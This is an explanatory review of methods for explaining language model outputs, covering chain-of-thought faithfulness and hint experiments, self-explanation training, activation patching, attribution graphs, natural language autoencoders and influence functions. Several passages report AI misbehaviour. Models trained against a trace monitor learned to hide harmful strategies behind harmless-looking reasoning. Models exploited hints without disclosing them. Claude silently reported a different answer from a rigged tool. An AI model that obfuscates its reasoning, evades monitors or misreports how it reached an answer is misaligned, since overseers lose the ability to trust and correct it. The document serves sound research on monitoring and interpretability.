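Barez and colleagues measured how often researchers treat traces as explanations. They collected 1,000 papers, dated from April 2024 to June 2025, whose abstracts mentioned chain-of-thought reasoning, and used GPT-4o to sort them by their claims, based on excerpts from each. In 217 papers, the central claims depended on the trace being faithful. Of these, 186 used traces in their method, for example to diagnose a model's errors, and 31 relied on them for safety or deployment. Another 152 presented traces to readers as explanations but didn't build on them.

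The share was higher in some fields where mistakes can cause serious harm, at 14 of 35 papers in medicine and 14 of 37 on autonomous systems, though these samples are small. The survey measured how much researchers rely on traces, but not how often the traces in those papers were unfaithful. Its exact figures also depend on GPT-4o's judgment of excerpts. But even if the true overall share were half as large, about one paper in ten would rely on an assumption that the hint experiments give reason to doubt.

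### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that researchers who use hint experiments mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A language model spreads its computation over many parts of the network at once, and a trace has to compress this into a few sentences. Barez and colleagues accept that much. They note that a model might find the square root of 144 by recalling that 12 × 12 = 144 and calculating the root at the same time, while the trace describes only one of these methods.

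American lenders can also leave out minor reasons when they refuse credit, but they must give the principal ones. In a hint experiment, the factor the model left out changed its answer, so the omission seems more like a lender failing to mention the missed payments that led to a refusal than one leaving out a detail. The exception is when the model was already undecided, because even a minor factor could then have changed its answer.

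Zaman and Srivastava repeated the hint experiment on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At least 80% of the traces for switched answers did not mention the hint. They then replaced each of those traces with three dots, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many of the tests and 60% in one, so at least some of the traces had affected the answer.

They also used mediation analysis. When the hint was the professor's opinion, they pasted a trace written with the hint into the same question without it, as in the experiment by Macar and colleagues. This made the hinted answer more likely, even though the trace never mentioned the hint. When the hint was an answer in a metadata tag, more of its effect bypassed the trace. The results were less consistent for a larger reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, whose traces made the answer in the metadata tag less likely.

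These results show that a trace can carry the influence of a hint it doesn't mention, but not that the trace names the cause. Suppose a model adopts the professor's answer and then writes a poor argument for it. Pasting that argument into another prompt would make the same answer more likely, and deleting it might change the answer back. The trace could therefore meet the conditions of relevance and dependence even though a reader couldn't tell from it that the professor was involved.

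Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is that a model may mention the hint if it gets more attempts. They sampled 128 traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. If n traces lead to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, that chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces out of n. For Google's Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, it reached nearly 90% with 16 traces. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

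But the formula gives high values even when mentions are rare. If only 4 of 32 traces mention the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention is 95% with 16 traces, but 12.5% for a user who reads only one. Zaman and Srivastava reply that luck would have raised the figure for every kind of hint, whereas in the small models it hardly rose for the metadata tag or for black squares that marked the suggested option. But it would also have stayed flat if the models almost never mentioned those hints.

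*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) defends traces on different grounds. According to a summary by Barez and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues argue that a model needs its intermediate steps on hard tasks, so the trace is part of the computation. They also argue that some kinds of harmful behavior take planning, and that a monitor that reads the trace has a good chance of seeing the plan. Hint experiments therefore test traces where the model needs them least. Choosing option C because a professor prefers it, for example, takes no planning. This fits the evidence in the previous section that models rely more on their traces when questions are hard.

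Monitoring is also less demanding than explanation. A monitor can succeed if the trace contains any sign of a harmful plan, even if the trace leaves out most of what caused the output. But an explanation for someone who was refused a loan has to give the reasons that led to the refusal.

Barez and colleagues defend holding models to a higher standard than people, who also rationalize their decisions. They point out that other people can often check a professional's reasons against documents, while many papers accept a model's reasoning traces without any such check. Researchers can also inspect a model's activations, which makes faithfulness a realistic technical goal. This is a good argument where decisions have serious consequences.

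### Can training make traces more honest?

Chua and Evans suggest that using fixed rules to reward reasoning models encourages faithful traces, which would explain why these models mention hints more often. Pavel Izmailov of New York University, who also works with Anthropic's reasoning team, doubts that current training rewards faithfulness. NYU's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that he told Quanta, "I would say the chances are not very high."

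Chen and colleagues provide some support for these doubts. According to Young, they found that models trained to exploit hints for a higher reward mentioned using them less than 2% of the time. Training can also change what a reasoning trace contains without changing what the model does. Barez and colleagues report an example from Baker and colleagues' *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), in which models whose reward depended partly on a monitor that read their traces learned to write harmless-looking traces while secretly carrying out harmful strategies.

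Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 method that rewards models for disclosing when a cue influenced them, which reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%. Zaman and Srivastava point out that the cues in the final test closely resembled those in training. A model may have learned to mention planted cues, such as professors and answer keys, without becoming any more likely to mention other causes of its answers.

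### Explanations on request

A user who can't see the trace, or doesn't trust it, may ask the model to explain an answer it has already given. Sarkar regards such an explanation as just more predicted text and calls it an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to explain. A real explanation would draw on facts about the earlier run, such as the activations or training data behind the answer.

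Sarkar argues that asking for the answer and the explanation in the same prompt may lead to a better answer, but that the explanation is still a series of predicted tokens with no special connection to how the model chose that answer.

Sarkar's argument is weaker than it seems, because predicted tokens can state something true, as when a model names Austin as the capital of Texas. The conclusion also requires that the model have no access to the computation that produced the answer, and a transformer does have some. If the prompt and the answer are still in the context, the activations at those positions are the same as when the model wrote the answer, because each position depends only on the text up to that point. The model can draw on those activations through attention while it writes its explanation. Experiments are needed to determine whether it uses them to describe how it reached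 the answer.

For ordinary models, the evidence mostly favors Sarkar. Claude described adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but tracing showed that it had used a different method. In the credit-risk study, Gemma's statement about debt conflicted with its SHAP values. *Mind the Gap* tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. The models had to pick out the parts of a text that had led to their classification, or change the text so that the classification would be different. Their explanations largely agreed with human judgment but still differed from their actual reasoning.

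Sarkar suggests that a chatbot asked to explain an answer should state that it can't explain its own behavior, then offer arguments for and against the answer. These arguments could still help the user decide whether the answer is right. They would have helped the New York lawyers only if the lawyers had then looked up the cases.

### Training a model to describe itself

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, by Li, Guo and colleagues, tests whether models can learn to give the kind of explanation that Sarkar says they can't. The researchers chose Llama 3.1 8B as the model to explain and used experiments on it to create questions with known answers. There were three kinds of question:

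- What kind of text activates a particular feature, meaning a direction in the model's activations? The answer might be "city names".
- How would the output for "Paris is the capital of" change if some of its activations came from the same sentence about Rome?
- Would the model's answer to a multiple-choice question change if part of the prompt, such as "Hint: B", were missing?

They then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B and other models to answer these questions about Llama. For the first kind of question, they inserted the feature into the explaining model's input in place of a token. The table gives two scores out of 100. One measures how closely the descriptions of features matched reference descriptions. The other measures how well descriptions of the model's full activations predicted when similar activations would occur.

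| Model giving the explanation | Features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not trained for this | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The trained copy described Llama 3.1 8B better than Qwen did. It also did better on full activations than a Llama model almost nine times its size. Li and colleagues report a similar advantage for the other two kinds of question and conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals.

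That phrase suggests more self-knowledge than the table supports. Llama 3 8B, a separate but closely related model, explained Llama 3.1 8B just as well as the copy did. The 70-billion-parameter model's score on features also rose from 63.9 to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation step between the two models' activations. So a model seems to explain another better when their internals are similar, even if it isn't a copy. Even the copy isn't quite explaining itself, because training changed it while the model it describes stayed the same.

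Still, these results contradict the general claim that language models cannot explain themselves. Text made of predicted tokens can describe a computation accurately if training rewards accuracy. The results don't make ordinary explanations more trustworthy, because the untrained model scored only 40.1 on features even though the researchers gave it the feature and used the best of five attempts.

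The question about the missing hint comes closest to what a coefficient offers. It asks the model to predict what would happen without one part of the prompt, and anyone can check the prediction by deleting that part and running the model again. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose to train models on checks of this kind. Developers usually reward each response separately. Pres and colleagues want to reward consistency between responses as well, by choosing parameters θ that maximize

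L(θ) + λ × (average of φ)

Here L(θ) measures how well the model does at its ordinary training task. The score φ is 0 if a set of related responses is consistent and −1 if it isn't, and λ sets the weight given to consistency.

Suppose a model refuses a loan and writes that the two missed payments were decisive. The trainer removes the missed payments from the application and asks again. If the model approves the loan, its explanation was consistent with its behavior, and φ is 0. If it refuses again, φ is −1. Training could then improve the score by changing either the model's stated reasons or its decisions so that the two match. Changing the decisions could be just as useful to a lender, provided the reasons are good.

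So far this is mostly a proposal, and the check changes only the factors that the model named. If the applicant's postcode also affected the decision but the explanation didn't mention it, removing the missed payments might still lead to approval, and the explanation would pass. Hint experiments can detect an omission like this, but only when the researchers already know which factor to look for. Training would have to include both kinds of test, and someone would still have to think of testing the postcode.

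Pres and colleagues also acknowledge that consistency could reduce performance on some tasks, and that a model might learn to avoid contradictions by giving overly cautious answers. It would be hard to find a contradiction in a refusal letter that gives "a combination of factors" as the reason, but the applicant wouldn't know what to change.

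## Can the causes be traced through the model's internal computation?

If a refusal letter doesn't mention the postcode, researchers can look inside the model to check whether the postcode influenced it. Anyone who has the parameters can record every activation during a run, or overwrite an activation and let the run continue. But the activations are thousands of unlabeled numbers, and it is hard to trace them to causes that a person would recognize.

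### Copying an activation between runs

The basic experiment is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another and measures how the output changes. It takes three runs, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The clean run uses the original prompt, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The corrupt run uses a changed prompt, in this example with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". The patched run repeats one of these but replaces a chosen activation with its value from the other.

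Suppose the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento" is 4 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupt run. Copying one activation from the Dallas run into the Oakland run raises the difference from −3 to 2.5. The share of the gap that this restores is

(2.5 − (−3)) / (4 − (−3)) = 5.5 / 7

or about 79%. For this question, that activation carries most of what distinguishes Dallas from Oakland.

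Copying a clean activation into the corrupt run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. Copying a corrupt activation into the clean run tests whether the model needs the original. The two tests can give different results. Suppose two attention heads (parallel attention calculations within a layer) both carry the information "Texas", and either one is enough to produce "Austin". Corrupting one head then changes nothing, but restoring either one brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting one loses the answer, but restoring one may do nothing.

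The result also depends on the replacement value, just as it does when replacing a missing word in the input. Some researchers set an activation to zero or to its average instead of copying it from another prompt. The 2026 paper *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports a case where zeroing neurons and replacing their activations with values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

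### Reading a fact is not using it

Patching can locate a cause without identifying the information it carries. To find out what an activation contains, researchers often train a probe, like the one that predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers from its activations. If a probe can use activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the activations contain information about sentiment. But the language model may not use that information in the same way as the probe, or at all.

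Suppose two entries of an activation, x₁ and x₂, are almost always equal, and the model's later layers multiply x₂ by 3 and don't use x₁. A probe that uses only x₁ could classify every review correctly. Setting x₁ to zero would change the probe's prediction but not the model's output. The lender had a similar problem with two debt ratios that moved together, but here researchers can change one entry without the other to test which one affects the output.

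Single entries and neurons are rarely this tidy, because each one is usually involved in many features. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁ × d₁ + a₂ × d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each a is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training penalizes both errors in the sum and the use of many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. People then label a feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

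*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests whether importance scores identify the features that matter. Xie and Al-Moubayed split GPT-2 Small's activations into 32,768 features and trained two probes on them to classify film reviews. The probes were right about three times in four. They scored the features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method. Then they raised 116 features one at a time and measured how much GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" changed relative to its logit for "awful".

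For the probe with a hidden layer, the three attribution methods' rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but at most 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right. The weights of the simpler, linear probe hardly predicted the size of the effects (a correlation of 0.10), but predicted their direction better (0.41).

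Part of this gap arises because the scores explained the probes' predictions, while the measured effects were on GPT-2's own output. The experiment therefore partly measures the difference between the information a probe detects and the information the model uses. The measurement was also noisy. The logits moved in the expected direction only 77% of the time when the researchers deleted a sentiment word from a sentence, and 70% of the time when they added a clause with a known sentiment. And GPT-2 Small is a tiny model by current standards.

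### From features to a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for tracing features from the prompt to the output. The features approximate the model's feedforward steps rather than only re-expressing its activations. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the approximated feedforward output of that layer and all later ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest set had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

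To explain one token of output, the researchers build an attribution graph:

1. They replace the feedforward neurons with features. The features imitate the neurons imperfectly, so the researchers add an error term wherever the two differ, which makes the activations match the real ones.
2. They hold the attention weights fixed at their values in the real run, along with the numbers that rescale activations between steps.
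3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, a feature's input is a plain sum.
4. They remove the features and connections with the least influence on the output, and group similar features by hand.

In step 3, the input to a feature t is

input to t = Σ (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

where s runs over everything earlier in the graph that feeds into t. Here is how the sum might look for a feature that promotes the word "Austin", with invented numbers:

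| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 2.0 | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 1.5 | 0.8 | +1.2 |
| Error terms | | | +0.3 |
| Total | | | 2.7 |

If the total is above the feature's threshold, the feature becomes active with a strength of 2.7 and contributes to later features. Golden's linear system also froze the attention weights, but it mapped the words directly to the output. An attribution graph adds intermediate steps that people can label.

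### How close is this to a table of coefficients?

The graph looks more like the loan table than anything else inside a standard language model does, so it is worth checking against the five properties of a coefficient.

The contributions add up exactly only if they include the error terms, which are the unexplained remainder. In one representative graph for an 18-layer test model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt. The rest started at error terms and couldn't be traced further, because error terms have no inputs.

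The graph predicts some effects of changing a feature. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features in the real model, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after the change and much worse many layers later. A graph made for one prompt is a poor guide to the effects of changing that prompt, because a different word can change the attention weights that the graph holds fixed.

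The part of each connection that doesn't pass through attention stays the same for every prompt. These fixed weights would be the best candidates for real coefficients, but many of the largest ones join features with no obvious relation, and some join features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues could interpret them clearly mainly for addition, where it was possible to restrict the analysis to features active on sums.

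People name the features and sometimes get the names wrong. Even for arithmetic as simple as addition, the researchers at first thought a feature meant "the sum ends in 5", when it actually meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Features can also be narrower than their labels. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve prompts with the word "during", but no single feature was active in all twelve.

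A graph has no standard errors to show readers how much it would change if the researchers trained a new set of features.

### Adding 36 and 59

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph shows the steps in the two routes that Claude 3.5 Haiku used. On the rough-size route, features for "add something near 57" lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to "the sum is near 92". The last-digit route combines a 6 and a 9 and leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together, these results give 95.

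The step that combines the 6 and the 9 works like an entry in a memorized addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the model needs such a step because a feature that took its input directly from the two numbers could not detect a sum of 5 without also responding to other sums. Suppose the feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, and the feature is active when the total is positive. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both totals are positive. Swapping the second numbers gives 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. These two totals add up to the same amount as the first two, so at least one of them must be positive, and the feature also responds to a sum of 4 or 6. Features that each recognize a narrower combination avoid this problem.

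The researchers tested the routes by reversing the sign of groups of features in the real model. Reversing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last place, and left the rough-size route mostly intact. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model output 91. So the two routes behave separately, though the labels don't predict every answer.

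*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) also traced the sum in the conversation where Claude described carrying the 1, and found the same kinds of features. Something like carrying could still take place in the parts of the computation that the graph's error terms cover, but the interventions show that the model relied on the two routes.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in texts that contain no written sum. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, it helped the model predict the year 1995, since a volume's year is its number plus 1959. Replacing it with the feature for adding a 9 and a 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is more like a coefficient than anything a graph for one prompt can show, because the feature had the same effect in a very different context.

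### Where the trail goes cold

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even they capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One reason is that the features are an imperfect substitute for the neurons. Without the error terms, the best replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the match may be better on ordinary text. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports 59% for GPT-2 Small.

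Goodfire chose a task that other researchers had already analyzed. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should complete the year with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that favor later years and suppress earlier ones, whatever the starting year. Goodfire's features were relevant to the task but worked differently. The most influential one for "18" promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another was active only for starting years ending in 06 to 14. The features may not match how the model itself divides the computation.

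Error terms can also hide the part of the computation a researcher wants to trace. When a user used scrambled spelling to ask for malware and Claude refused, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms. The graph contained features for refusing, but it could not be used to trace what had activated them.

Attention is a bigger gap, because the graph includes the information that attention moves from one token to another but leaves out why attention moved it. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph attributes the next word, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that attention selected that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Asked when World War II ended, Claude chose option B, 1945. The graph traced "B" to a feature marking the correct option but didn't show how the model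 identified that option, so it explains very little about why Claude chose B over the other answers.

Finally, the absence of a feature's activity can be a cause. Claude has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. When the model makes up an answer about a partly familiar name, part of the explanation is that those features were off. An ordinary graph contains only active features, so researchers have to suspect that an inactive feature matters before they can look for it.

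### One task, many circuits

An attribution graph covers one prompt. Researchers often hope to find something more general called a circuit, a small part of the network that performs a whole task. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looked for one in a standard task, where the model reads a sentence such as "When Kelly and Jack went to the store, Jack gave a drink to" and should continue with "Kelly". They wrote 3,000 such prompts, using 15 wordings and both orders of the names, and traced a separate circuit for each prompt the model got right.

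None of the three models studied had a single circuit for the task. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two families according to the order of the names in the prompt. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they grouped mainly by the prompt's wording. In Gemma 2 2B, they grouped only weakly by either. Some general explanation is still possible, because one typical circuit can represent those for many similar prompts.

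Different circuits don't necessarily perform different computations. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in five Pythia models, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to follow A B C with D. They searched for circuits separately on common and rare tokens and obtained 75. The circuits for rare tokens were larger, but connections found only for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99% of the performance. Even repeated searches on the same kind of token gave different circuits.

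This makes the families found by Franco and colleagues harder to interpret. Their circuits vary systematically with the prompt, but so did the circuits for rare and common tokens, which turned out to do the same thing. Franco and colleagues also compared the information passing through their circuits and found that different attention heads sometimes played similar roles in different families. Showing that two families use different mechanisms would require testing each circuit on the other family's prompts.

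Such tests don't always give the same result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examined circuits produced by different but defensible analysis choices and found that they were not interchangeable. The scoring method can also hide these differences. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every connection that leaves its parts, including connections the search rejected. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

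### Can several explanations fit the same network?

A more basic objection is that even a perfect score wouldn't single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network computed whether exactly one of A and B is true. A programmer could write this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The two formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

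The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers found many parts of it that could each perform the full task on their own without error. For each part, they found several consistent interpretations of what its neurons computed. They also tested two candidate algorithms by changing the intermediate values in each, along with the matching activations in the network. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly under these changes, and each did so in more than one place in the network.

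This goes further than the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data. The lender may have had several sets of coefficients to choose from, but once it has chosen a model, it has only one set to report. Méloux and colleagues knew every parameter of their network and still had several incompatible accounts of how it worked.

Someone who only wants to predict or control the network can use any explanation that passes the tests. For example, both formulas give the right answer about what would happen if B were false. But the tests can't show that the network *first* checks whether both inputs are true. This limit matters more to an applicant who asks why a bank's model refused a loan, because the letter has to name the factors the system used, and two explanations that pass the same tests might name different ones.

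This study used toy networks, and a large model might allow fewer alternative explanations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examined pre-trained language models from three families and tested every subset of certain small groups of neurons. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This is only partly reassuring, because people often want borderline decisions explained.

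### Putting activations into words

Graphs take hours to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that is meant to avoid them. It uses two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that lets the reconstructor closely match the original activation.

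The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation would score 0, and reproducing each activation exactly would score 1. To get readable text, they first trained both copies on Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking at various points in a text. That gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

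One test used a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited texts into activations, then added the difference to the model's real activation at the line break. Claude then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

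The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were garbled. Replacing the activation outright with the rebuilt one didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. So the description captured something that influences the next line, but either it missed part of the plan or part of the plan is stored elsewhere.

The method has been most useful for suggesting what to investigate. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but not the answer. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using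 the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model was processing the question.

Many of the details are made up, though. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's output included the name of a chronicle that doesn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighboring tokens. These checks work only for claims about the text, which anyone can read. They can't confirm claims that the model suspects it is being tested or plans to deceive, which are the claims that make the method attractive.

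### Does a good reconstruction make the description true?

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that rebuilding an activation from a description doesn't test whether the description is true. The description can contain enough information to pick out the right activation and still be false about what the activation does. Similarly, "the man drinking champagne" may be enough to find someone at a party even if his glass contains sparkling water.

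A later experiment shows that descriptions can score well without being accurate. Researchers trained one natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way, and another whose starting examples were descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the ordinary version explained 70% of the variance and the other explained 68%. Claude then judged the claims that each version made about new texts, and found 7.6% of the ordinary version's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the other's. The ordinary version had started at 21%, so training had made its descriptions less accurate while its score went up.

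The likely reason is that a description needs only a little accurate content to score well. Even Claude's false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a version trained only on the paragraph about that word reached 0.67. The other paragraphs can be almost worthless without lowering the score much. Training does remove some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting description, it disappeared from all of them within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space and gave no information about the activation.

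The experiment used one fairly old model with 7 billion parameters and a small training set, and the judge compared claims with the text, not with the model's internal computation. Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6 made far more accurate claims, with 64% of those about themes and 24% of those about details judged plausible, but it explained less of the variance, about 61%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the reconstruction score than against descriptions in general. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that users of the method still apply this score as their main criterion.

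Researchers have since tried to reduce the invented claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that would fit a description instead of a single one, which slowed the growth of false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final phase in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. This improved accuracy substantially, but doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague, and vague descriptions are less likely to be wrong.

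Bazzani and Mossing also found that the descriptions can contain real information that is missing from the model's answers. Under almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B was better at identifying a writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. As with a probe, this shows that the information is in the activations but leaves open whether the model uses it to choose the next word.

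Bazzani and Mossing tested the causal question separately, with a version of the hint experiments. Qwen saw 30 examples in which a black square marked the correct option, then answered a multiple-choice question in which the square marked a wrong one. When Qwen answered incorrectly, a judge decided from the description alone whether the square had caused the error. They checked the judge's answers by removing the square and running the model again. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods based on activations, including this one, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behavior. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the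 model would have done with a different prompt.

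## Can an output be traced to the training data?

Prompts, reasoning traces and activations explain an output only if we take the model's parameters for granted. Those parameters depend on the text used to train the model, and finding which text shaped them is called training-data attribution. In a regression, this can be done exactly, because a statistician can calculate how a prediction would change if one row of the data were missing.

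### Deleting one sale from a regression

Suppose a least-squares model predicts house prices from past sales. Its prediction for a house in its own data, called the fitted value, is a weighted sum of all the observed prices:

fitted value for house i = hᵢ₁ × y₁ + hᵢ₂ × y₂ + … + hᵢₙ × yₙ

The weights depend only on the inputs, such as floor area, not on the prices. The weight of a house's price in its own fitted value is its leverage, h. Leverage is between 0 and 1 and is highest for unusual houses, because few other sales provide information about them.

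Suppose a house sold for $305,000, its fitted value is $300,000 and its leverage is 0.2. In thousands of dollars, its own price supplies 0.2 × 305 = 61 of the 300, and the other sales supply 239. The residual e, which is the price minus the fitted value, is 5. If the analyst deletes this sale and fits the model again, the fitted value falls by

h × e / (1 − h) = 0.2 × 5 / 0.8 = 1.25

or $1,250. The formula gives this result without refitting the model.

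The sale contributed $61,000 of the $300,000 prediction, but deleting it changes the prediction by only $1,250. If the house had sold for $298,750, the fitted value would also have been $298,750, and deleting the sale would not have changed it. A row's share of a prediction can therefore be very different from the effect of removing the row. Training-data attribution is usually meant to measure the effect of removal.

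Most rows have far less influence than this one. The leverages add up to the number of coefficients, including the intercept, so a model with four coefficients and 1,000 sales has an average leverage of 0.004. At that leverage, deleting a sale with a residual of $5,000 would change that sale's fitted value by about $20.

### From deletion to influence functions

Influence functions extend this idea to other models by estimating what would happen if one training example counted slightly less. Koh and Liang brought them from statistics to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). In the version that Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use, the influence of a training text z on an output z′ is

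influence = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is lower when the model gives a text a higher probability. The gradient ∇L(z) has one entry per parameter, showing how the loss on the training text z would change if that parameter rose slightly. ∇L(z′) is the same for the output z′. H is the Hessian, a table describing the curvature of the average training loss. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts ∇L(z) into an estimate of how far the parameters would move if the model were trained without z. Dividing the influence by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in the output's loss if z were removed.

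A training text's influence on an output depends on the curvature of the loss as well as on the gradients. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient is (2, 1) for the output and (1, −4) for the training text. Multiplying the matching entries and adding gives 2 − 4 = −2, which would mean the text made the output less likely. But if the curvature is 1 along the first parameter and 10 along the second, the second parameter moves only a tenth as far, and its term shrinks from −4 to −0.4. The influence is then 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, so the text made the output more likely.

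For the house sale, an influence function estimates h × e, or 1.00, while the exact value is 1.25. At a leverage of 0.004, the two differ by 0.4%. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes such estimates as near-perfect for linear and logistic regression, which would include the loan model.

Neural networks usually violate the formula's assumptions. As Sindlinger and colleagues explain, the formula requires that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upward in every direction. A network's loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions, and developers rarely train until it stops falling. In a flat direction, the formula would divide by zero. Researchers avoid this by adjusting the curvature, but then the result no longer estimates the effect of retraining without the text. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets its scores as the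 trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight.

The Hessian is also enormous. For GPT-3, it would have 175 billion rows and 175 billion columns. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to study models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with 300 million in the largest earlier application. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compressed the gradients and scored up to 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Computing scores for large models is therefore possible, but the scores may be wrong.

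### Training again without the data

The direct test of an influence score is to remove some training data, retrain the model and compare the result with the score's prediction. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched the effects of such changes to the data.

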